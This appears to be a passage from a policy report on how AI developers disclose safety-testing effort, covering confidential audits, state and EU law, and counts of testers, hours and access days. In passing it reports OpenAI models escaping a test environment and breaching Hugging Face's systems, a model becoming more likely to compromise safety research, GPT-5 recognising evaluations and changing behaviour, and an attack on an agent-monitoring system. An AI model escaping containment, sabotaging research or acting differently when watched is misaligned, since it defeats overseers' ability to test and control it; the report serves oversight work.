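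The theory also depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign, and many may not. Suppose readers always assume a silent developer is average, at 0.5. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a developer publishes only if its quality is at least 0.6, so 60% stay silent instead of 20%. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed much more than others. They suggest that business customers need the information to judge the risks they take on, while consumers are less able to use it. If so, developers that sell mainly to consumers lose little by staying silent.

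Treating a withheld figure as a bad sign assumes that everyone agrees on what a good figure would be. Readers would usually prefer a lower rate of harmful responses, but 2,000 hours of testing could come from a thorough developer, an inefficient one, or one whose model had unusual problems. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect a developer that withholds its hours than one that withholds the results of a standard safety test, which helps the case for keeping effort private.

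### Whether outsiders can check results

Results can replace effort figures only if outsiders can check the results. If a developer asks the public to ignore how hard it worked but reports results that nobody else can reproduce, the public has to trust it about both its effort and its results.

In 2026, a team led by Michael Riegler at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team assessed the documents and didn't test the models. It concluded that outsiders lack the software, computing budgets or settings to reproduce several headline results, but this conclusion doesn't show that those results are wrong.

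Simula found similar practices at the other companies. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination, which makes it harder to tell whether its models' scores are inflated.

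The analysis also shows that a flattering choice of results can mislead readers, just as a flattering choice of effort figures can. At the launch, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Simula, the card also contained a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Both findings can be true, because a broad average can stay flat while one behaviour gets much worse. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since a sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Simula complained that Anthropic had placed the bad news beneath a reassuring headline.

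Access is another obstacle. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control directive, so nobody outside the company could run even the public tests. Before that, outsiders could test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public. Fable 5's scores also depended on how evaluators handled refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when the safeguards flagged a prompt, evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to the older Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its index. On a test of 100 equally weighted tasks, eight such cases could change the score by up to eight points.

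Risk tests are even harder to check than capability tests. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to reproduce a risk test, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards. These findings cover 2025 models, but Simula's analysis suggests that newer cards have the same problem.

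Some results also depend on how hard the testers tried. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examines eight release documents from four companies and highlights a warning in OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. OpenAI said its tests gave only a lower bound on risk, because more prompting, further training, better supporting software or longer runs could reveal more capability. A model that fails a dangerous task in ten attempts may still succeed in a thousand. Readers can't interpret the failure without knowing roughly how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed, so a developer can't sensibly publish the result of this kind of test alone.

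Outside testers can do some of the checking. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that findings from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with the company's own risk assessment. That agreement is stronger evidence if METR had access to the final model for a month than if it had access to an early version for two days. Readers who want to rely on an outside check therefore need to know how long the evaluator had access, which is a measure of effort.

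Developers could make more of their results checkable by publishing code and prompts, along with the rate at which each method detects known flaws. This isn't safe for every test. The full prompts and answers from a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, so only people whom the developer or a government trusts can check the result. A regulator or auditor could check it in confidence and ask to see the hours and staffing records at the same time.

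## The case for reporting effort in confidence to regulators and auditors

Supporters of confidential reporting want developers to show their full effort figures to a regulator or auditor, who would check them against company records and publish a judgement on whether the figures were accurate and the testing was adequate. The figures themselves would not be public, so rivals and attackers wouldn't see them. This would remove several of the reasons that developers and analysts give for withholding them.

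Suppose a developer reports 2,000 hours of outside red teaming. Someone who reads the number in a system card can't check it, but an auditor can compare it with the testers' contracts, invoices and query logs. If the logs show only 600 hours of activity, the auditor can ask about the other 1,400. The testers may have spent them writing reports, or the company may have counted time when nobody was working. An auditor can also see who the company left out of the count.

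Developers might disclose more if they could report in confidence. In the simplified model of disclosure described earlier, developers stay silent if the quality of their safety work is below twice the cost of publishing. If reporting to an auditor cut that cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the share of developers staying silent would fall from 20% to 4%, provided the auditor published an accurate grade for each developer. An auditor could also distinguish a developer that never counted its safety hours from one that counted them and withheld an unflattering total.

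OpenAI already writes an internal Safeguards Report on the protections for its riskier models and publishes a summary in the system card. Publishing only a summary keeps sensitive details from attackers, but an internal report doesn't give the public an independent check.

### What an auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside checks. It proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to information the public can't see. Some of the records auditors would see contain effort figures, though the plan isn't specifically about safety effort. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) give auditors progressively more access and stronger grounds for confidence.

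| Level | Length | Access to staff and staffing records | Computing records | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, list of key staff, some interviews | Company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Interviews across several departments | Records of how the company allocates computing power | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Interviews with all relevant staff | Detailed accounts with cryptographic proof of origin | Several million dollars a year |
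| AAL-4 | Continuous | Interviews at short notice by several independent teams | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips themselves | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor could count the names on a safety team but would have trouble learning how much of their time went to safety. At AAL-2, the auditor might learn from interviews that a team of 30 spends half its time on product work. The auditor would also get samples of testing logs and rerun some of the company's tests to confirm they took place as described. The list of records doesn't include hours of red teaming as a separate item, so an auditor would have to request them or work them out from the logs.

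Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-2 matters more for effort figures because it is the first level to include computing records. Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Ruling out a hidden training run or a false set of accounts would require the two highest levels, which weren't yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

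The paper also warns that an accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole. For example, an auditor might confirm that testers spent 1,000 hours on a public product, while a more powerful internal version received no outside testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole organisation. That would help with a weakness of published effort figures, which mostly describe single exercises.

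### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In one early assessment, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In another, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

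The second assessment had serious limits. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

The proposal focuses on the risks of AI that developers use internally. It covers how developers monitor AI agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether models behave as intended. Its example documents are assessment results, agent logs and incident reports, and don't include staffing lists or computing budgets. But evaluators could request any other information they needed, and a developer that refused would have to give them a specific reason.

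Staffing figures would often be relevant. Suppose a monitoring system flags 3,000 suspicious actions a week and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 250 hours, so two full-time reviewers with 80 hours between them would leave about two-thirds unread. An evaluator who saw only the monitoring software might conclude that the system worked well.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. As the practice matured, evaluators could take the worst cases to a government.

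### What the law requires

None of the laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to publish a specific effort figure. The EU comes closest to requiring one in confidence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time they release a model.

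The report must include a description of "the access and other resources provided" to internal testing teams and independent evaluators. An appendix says that testing teams need adequate time, computing budgets, staffing and engineering support. It defines "adequate" mostly in words, though it gives the example of at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer could probably comply by giving a description with few numbers, but the AI Office would then struggle to judge whether the resources were adequate. Independent evaluators can send their part of the information straight to the AI Office, so the office has a source other than the developer.

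The code also says that a developer's management must oversee the allocation of people, money and computing power to those who manage serious risks. The Model Report doesn't have to state the amounts, but developers must keep track of key risk management decisions and be ready to show them to the AI Office.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. The interim version must justify the release but needn't describe evaluation resources, so the AI Office may not learn how much time the evaluators had until three weeks after the launch. The public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary covers results and safeguards in general terms, and the developer can remove sensitive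 commercial information.

The code sets no fines, but under Article 101 of the AI Act the Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It is less clear whether this covers a false figure in a Model Report that the developer sent without such a request, but the Commission could then formally request that figure.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require developers to summarise the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, but none requires hours, headcounts or budgets. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published report if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal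 use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They cover risk rather than effort, but a future law could use the same channel for effort figures.

California's ban on materially false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that carefully estimated 1,000 hours of testing would probably be safe if the true total was 700. An invented figure wouldn't be exempt, but the state would first have to discover that it was false. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, and they may be the only people outside management who know that a number is false.

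New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required transparency reports as identical. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sends the confidential summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included outside audits, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version dropped them.

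Illinois kept the audit requirement, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, and can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. If a developer reported 500 hours of outside testing, the auditor could ask for the records behind that number.

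The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and list everyone who worked on the audit, but the auditor doesn't have to report how many people work on safety at the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the developer can make the permitted redactions even if the state asks for access. So the auditor and the developer may be the only ones who see the full report.

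| Law | Effort information required | Who sees it | In force | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Description of testing teams' resources | AI Office | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | "Extent" of outside evaluators' involvement | Public, with redactions | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
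| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Public, with redactions | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois act | Same as California | Public, with redactions; auditor sees full records from 2028 | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million (0.005% of its revenue) for a first violation in any of the three states.

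The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. The argument is especially strong for effort figures, because outsiders can't check them by using the model.

### Who pays the auditor

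An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a developer as a client for five years. If a critical first report leads the developer to hire a different auditor, the original auditor loses $4 million in future fees, even though the developer paid for the first report in full.

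Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also suggest standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

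These protections would reduce the problem, but Illinois has adopted only some of them. The penalties section of its law applies to developers and sets no fine for an auditor that signs a careless report. Still, an auditor with a reputation to protect is probably a better check than the developer alone, especially on simple facts such as whether a testing company billed for 74 hours or 740.

### Whether regulators can keep up

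A regulator can check a figure only if it has people who understand the work. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wrote in July 2025 that the AI Office needed many more technical staff. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, so the office could compete with the UK AI Security Institute for talent. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 developers, so a unit of 100 would have about 7 to 20 people for each, although checking effort figures would be only a small part of their job.

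To pay for oversight, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and New York will charge them assessments. But the money won't immediately produce experts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that the audits need.

A short-staffed regulator could check a sample of figures instead of all of them. If a developer's report contains 20 effort figures, one of them false, a regulator that checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding the false one. If the developer includes one false figure in each of four such reports, the chance of catching at least one rises to 68%. Sampling could work quite well against a developer that lies repeatedly, but a 25% chance of a $1 million fine may not stop a large company from lying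 once.

Confidential reporting also takes time from the people who do safety work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work. They suggest template contracts and a dedicated contact at each company to reduce the burden. Checking a few existing records, such as invoices and query logs, should take much less time than a full assessment.

### What the public loses

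The public would have to trust a summary it can't check. Suppose Developer A spent 3,000 hours on outside red teaming, Developer B spent 300, and neither found a universal jailbreak. If the hours were published, a reader could calculate that A's result supports an upper bound on the hourly rate of finding one that is a tenth of B's. If an auditor reports only that both developers complied with the law, a reader can't tell the two results apart.

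An audit of compliance may not assess the quality of a developer's testing. The Illinois law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks but sets no minimum amount of testing. If a framework promises only "appropriate" outside testing, 20 hours might comply just as 2,000 would. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also compare developers with industry best practice and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. A published finding that a developer's testing was "well below the industry norm" would be useful to readers without revealing the number of hours, but only if auditors had seen enough companies to know the norm.

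Confidential reporting also weakens the argument that disclosure could slow a race. A developer that privately tells a regulator it will test for six weeks gives its rivals no reassurance. The regulator could help by publishing a median or a range for all developers, although it is harder to keep individual figures confidential when there are only a few. With two developers, for example, each could work out the other's figure from the average.

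New York will publish yearly reports from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, covering safety incidents and, optionally, other information relevant to the safety of frontier models. Combined effort figures would fit there, but neither state currently requires developers to supply them. Illinois may be able to ask for them without a new law, because its emergency management agency decides what information goes into the disclosure statement that large developers must file each year. The items the law lists are mostly about ownership and contact details, so a developer might challenge a request for its testing hours.

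## What counts of testers, hours and days show

System cards already contain enough figures on testing effort to check whether such figures show how hard a developer looked for problems. Readers can learn a good deal from them about a single exercise, but much less about how thoroughly the developer tested the whole model.

### Figures in the cards

Readers can follow the figures over several years in OpenAI's cards. The company reported more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4 in 2023 and more than 100 outside testers, working in four phases, for GPT-4o in 2024. The table's dates for those two models come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 list of how long outside evaluators had with various models. The other rows come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.6 and the *GPT-6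 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means OpenAI's account of the test gives no figure.

| Model | Who tested it | Testers | Hours | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Over 50 | – | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | Over 100 | – | Early March to late June 2024 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 16 | – | – |
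| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | – | 40 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | All outside red teaming | Over 400 | Over 5,000 | – |
| GPT-5 | Defence, intelligence and police specialists | 25 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Biology PhDs | 19 | About 380 | 10 days |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | – | 80 | 1 week |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft's own experts | Over 70 | – | "Several weeks" |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private firms | – | – | Over a month, from June 3 |
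| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | "Several rounds" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private firms | – | – | – |

OpenAI reported over 50 outside testers for GPT-4 and over 400 for GPT-5, but this doesn't show that it put eight times as much effort into testing GPT-5, because it didn't publish the hours GPT-4's testers worked. GPT-5's testers worked over 5,000 hours in total, or about 12.5 hours each if the true totals are close to the minimums OpenAI gave. GPT-4's 50 experts would have matched that total by working 100 hours each.

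The 5,000 hours that OpenAI reports for GPT-5 equal about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. In its accounts of red teaming and safeguard tests for the model, OpenAI gives hours for only two exercises, 380 for the one by biology PhDs and 80 for the one by FAR.AI. Together they make up about 9% of the total. OpenAI names the topics it prioritized, including violent attacks, jailbreaks and bioweapons, but doesn't say how many of the other 4,500 or so hours went to each.

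It is also unclear whether the total includes Microsoft's staff. "More than 70 experts" for "several weeks" could mean 280 hours, if 70 people each spent half a day on the model, or 8,400 hours, if they worked on it full-time for three weeks. The larger figure is more than OpenAI reports for all outside testers combined. Microsoft also ran almost a million automated conversations with the model, so a count of people may not be the best measure of its work. Chen adds that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and therefore not an independent tester.

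The biology PhDs' test is much better documented. OpenAI hired 19 people to find jailbreaks that would help someone build a bioweapon. About half had plenty of experience attacking OpenAI's models, and the others were computational biologists. They filed 46 reports of possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three reports contained instructions specific enough to be of practical use, or one per 127 hours. It concluded that its monitoring system would have blocked all three.

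This account includes the number of testers, their backgrounds, their hours, the length of the exercise and what they found. The rate still needs careful interpretation, because the testers shared their discoveries in a chat channel and built on one another's work. Nineteen people working separately for 20 hours each might have found less. But if OpenAI repeated the exercise in the same way for each new model, readers could see whether useful jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. Its accounts of private firms' testing of GPT-5.6 and Astra don't include hours, so readers can't make that comparison.

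Figures that appear close together in a card may come from separate tests. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI describes the 16 researchers and, three paragraphs later, FAR.AI's 40 hours, which were spent on a different test. OpenAI gives no hours for the researchers, so the two figures can't be combined to get two and a half hours per researcher. It does report that the researchers made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk.

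The same card describes effort more informatively for a trial of whether the agent helped people without biology training answer questions about making anthrax or a toxin called abrin. OpenAI reports that between 33 and 48 people took each version of the quiz, and that it designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. A reader can tell from these figures that the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, but couldn't tell that from the number of hours participants spent on the quizzes.

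### What is missing

Astra, the newest model in the table, has the fewest entries. The four private firms that attacked its safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get around the company's policies while leaving the model able to do the task. This is a better result than for GPT-5.6, whose testers found problems that OpenAI had to fix before launch. But for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported when the firms got access and that they worked for more than a month. Its account of the Astra testing gives no headcount, hours or dates. The testing may have been just as thorough, but without the hours, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate an upper bound on the rate of flaws, as they can for the Claude Fable 5 bounty.

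Some numbers in the cards look like testing effort but measure other things. OpenAI held a two-day workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders while preparing for models more dangerous than Astra. The workshop provided up to 50 person-days of expert advice, but none of that time was spent attacking the model. The Astra card also describes an attack on an operating system that took under 12 hours, but this was the model's working time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, who gave feedback on real uses of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes software migrations and the design of electronic devices in "prerelease testing", but these tested how useful the models are.

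Other developers tend to organise their safety documents by risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, and describes methods and results for each. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) follows the company's four risk domains, which include cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and adds an exploratory approach to misalignment. This arrangement suits readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous. Like the original model card, it doesn't require the developer to say who did the work or how long they spent.

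Anthropic's recent cards name several outside evaluators. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to the contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Anthropic's newest models has a METR report on their capabilities. Readers can use these names to judge an evaluator's reputation, and in METR's case perhaps to look up its own account of the work, but not to tell how many hours or days the testing took.

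A model may have been tested even if its developer doesn't report any testing. According to a timeline kept by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025 without mentioning outside testing, so a reader might have concluded that there had been none. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't say who they were.

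Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that safety experts had criticised it too. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The same reasoning could justify less testing, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessors probably poses few new risks. But without a report, readers can't check whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 less.

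### Days of access

Figures for access windows are easier to collect than figures for hours, because evaluators often publish them in their own reports. Chen's list includes only models with a specific or approximate access window. All come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so xAI, Meta and Chinese developers are absent. The list may have gaps or mistakes, because he used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only some of the entries himself. He asks readers to consult the originals. The GPT-5 entries match OpenAI's card.

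The table shows the clearest cases, with approximate conversions to business days. The last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

| Model | Evaluator | Reported time | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | 11–15 |
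| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 6 |
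| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release | 0 |

Two documents suggest how long evaluators should have. The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" when the system is substantially new. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the EU figure as a requirement, but "appropriate for most" allows some shorter tests. A minor update to a familiar model would be a reasonable exception under either document.

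None of the periods in the table clearly reaches 20 business days, and most are less than half that. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR got its first version of the model on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before OpenAI released it on August 7. However, METR's evaluation took about three weeks, and it isn't public whether METR had access right up to the release. The private firms that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards had about 25 business days between June 3 and the card's publication on July 9. That is the longest recent period with a known start date, but the firms' job was to find universal jailbreaks, which is only one part of an evaluation.

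Following one evaluator over time is more informative than averaging the whole table. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for a specialised coding model. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models seems to have fallen further, from about a week to three working days and then to nothing for Mythos 5.1. eWeek points out that Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, although that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. The table gives no duration for other Anthropic models the institute tested in 2026, so the decline may be less steady than it looks.

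### What extra time allows

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks, try known prompting methods and do some basic red teaming. They usually don't have time to invent a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build the software that a model needs for long tasks or rerun a test that failed for technical reasons. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and repeat their tests enough times to get reliable numbers.

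Repetition matters because models don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 of 20 attempts. The estimated success rate is 25%, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 44%. If it succeeds in 50 of 200 attempts, the interval narrows to between 19% and 31%. To tell whether the true rate is below 35%, an evaluator would need something like the larger sample. Each attempt at a long task can take hours of computer time, and somebody may have to read the transcript to see what went wrong.

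METR's work on GPT-5 shows why reading transcripts is worth the time. METR used an automated monitor to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. When staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach in response. In one case it identified the exact test environment. METR still thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the discovery affected how much the results could be trusted.

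Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example of how a short testing window can limit what testers report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Even with access until the day before launch, Apollo would have had eight business days with the second version, and it has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than the dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment, so the public got no finding on deception from Apollo.

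Evaluators don't always need more time to find serious problems. The UK institute often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The length of the testing period matters most when an evaluator reports that it found nothing serious.

Charnock and colleagues base their account on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't run the same evaluation for different lengths of time and compare the findings, so their paper supports the general claim that more time helps but not the specific figure of 20 days. A team that already has suitable tests might need ten days, while Apollo's difficulty with Opus 4.6 suggests that another might need months.

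Longer windows also have drawbacks. Someone at the developer has to support the evaluators, and the release may have to wait. Charnock and colleagues also mention that the model may change a lot during the 20 days. An evaluator who starts early may spend most of the period on a version that the public never uses.

The kind of access matters as well as the length. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which tests with deeper access uncovered dangerous behaviour that prompting had missed. So three weeks of black-box testing could reveal less than one week with fuller access. The figure of three weeks also leaves out the background information that OpenAI gave METR. METR believed this information made it much more confident in its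 GPT-5 conclusions than it had been in previous pre-release evaluations. OpenAI told it, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning.

### Why the figures don't compare

The number of days a test lasts can be a misleading measure of the work involved. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and 80 hours over one week testing GPT-5. The second test took twice as many hours in half as many days, which averages out to two full-time people, compared with half of one for the first.

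The biology PhDs who attacked GPT-5 had ten days but worked an average of 20 hours each, or two and a half full days. Charnock and colleagues equate longer access with more expert hours, which assumes that the number of staff stays the same. That is reasonable for a general argument about time, but it often won't hold when comparing two real evaluations. The length of access does limit the total hours, since a team of five working eight hours a day can put in at most 120 hours in three working days and 800 in 20. How close a team comes to the limit depends on its other commitments and how quickly it can start.

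The length of a single evaluation can depend on who reports it. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks, which is 40% longer. Both figures may be accurate, perhaps because METR also counted preparation or the writing of its report.

Counts of testing effort can also mislead when testers worked on a different version from the one released. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5. The UK institute identified seven universal attacks for ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing, but it carried out the first rounds on o3, a different model, with older safeguards. The attacks later worked on early versions of the agent, so the effort was useful. But if OpenAI had counted all those hours as testing of ChatGPT agent, the total would have included time spent on a system it had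 already replaced.

Some tests are meant to improve the system while they run. OpenAI repeatedly improved GPT-5.6's safeguards while the four private firms were attacking them, and before launch it fixed everything they found. This is probably better for users than testing a finished system for a month and publishing a list of its faults. However, it also means that "over a month" describes the whole process. If a developer installs its last fixes five days before release, the final safeguards have had at most five days of attacks by then, however long the testers spent on earlier versions.

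Some reported testing periods also run past the launch. GPT-4o's testers had access from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the model on May 13, so over a third of that time came too late to affect the decision to release it. Chen estimates that about two and a half months of testing came before the release, and OpenAI didn't say how long any individual tester had. Testing of GPT-5.6 was also due to continue after its launch. Later testing can still lead to fixes, so it is worth reporting, but including it in a single total makes the preparation for launch look longer than it was.

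A long testing window before launch can also come too late. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to deal with them would already have passed. The risks it was studying, such as a model sabotaging research or someone stealing it, begin when the developer starts using the model internally. An evaluator could have the full 20 business days before the public release and still have tested nothing before internal use began.

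### Shorter tests and a longer pause

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate the safety of its latest models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests.

In its reply, OpenAI accepts that testing took less time but not that it became less thorough. The public figures partly support the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, whereas METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. But METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as the article, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. METR is only one outside organisation, and the article also concerned OpenAI's own staff, whose testing time isn't in either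 table.

Automation could justify part of the reduction. A program that runs overnight can replace several days of repetitive work, and a developer can reuse it for the next model. Automation helps less with the tasks that Charnock and colleagues think short evaluations leave out, such as designing a test for an ability that no earlier model had. The number of days alone doesn't show whether a developer was efficient or hasty, so to check OpenAI's explanation, an outsider would need to know which tests the company ran before and after the change and how many people worked on them.

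Anthropic has announced a change in the other direction. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic intends to use it to improve security and alignment. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

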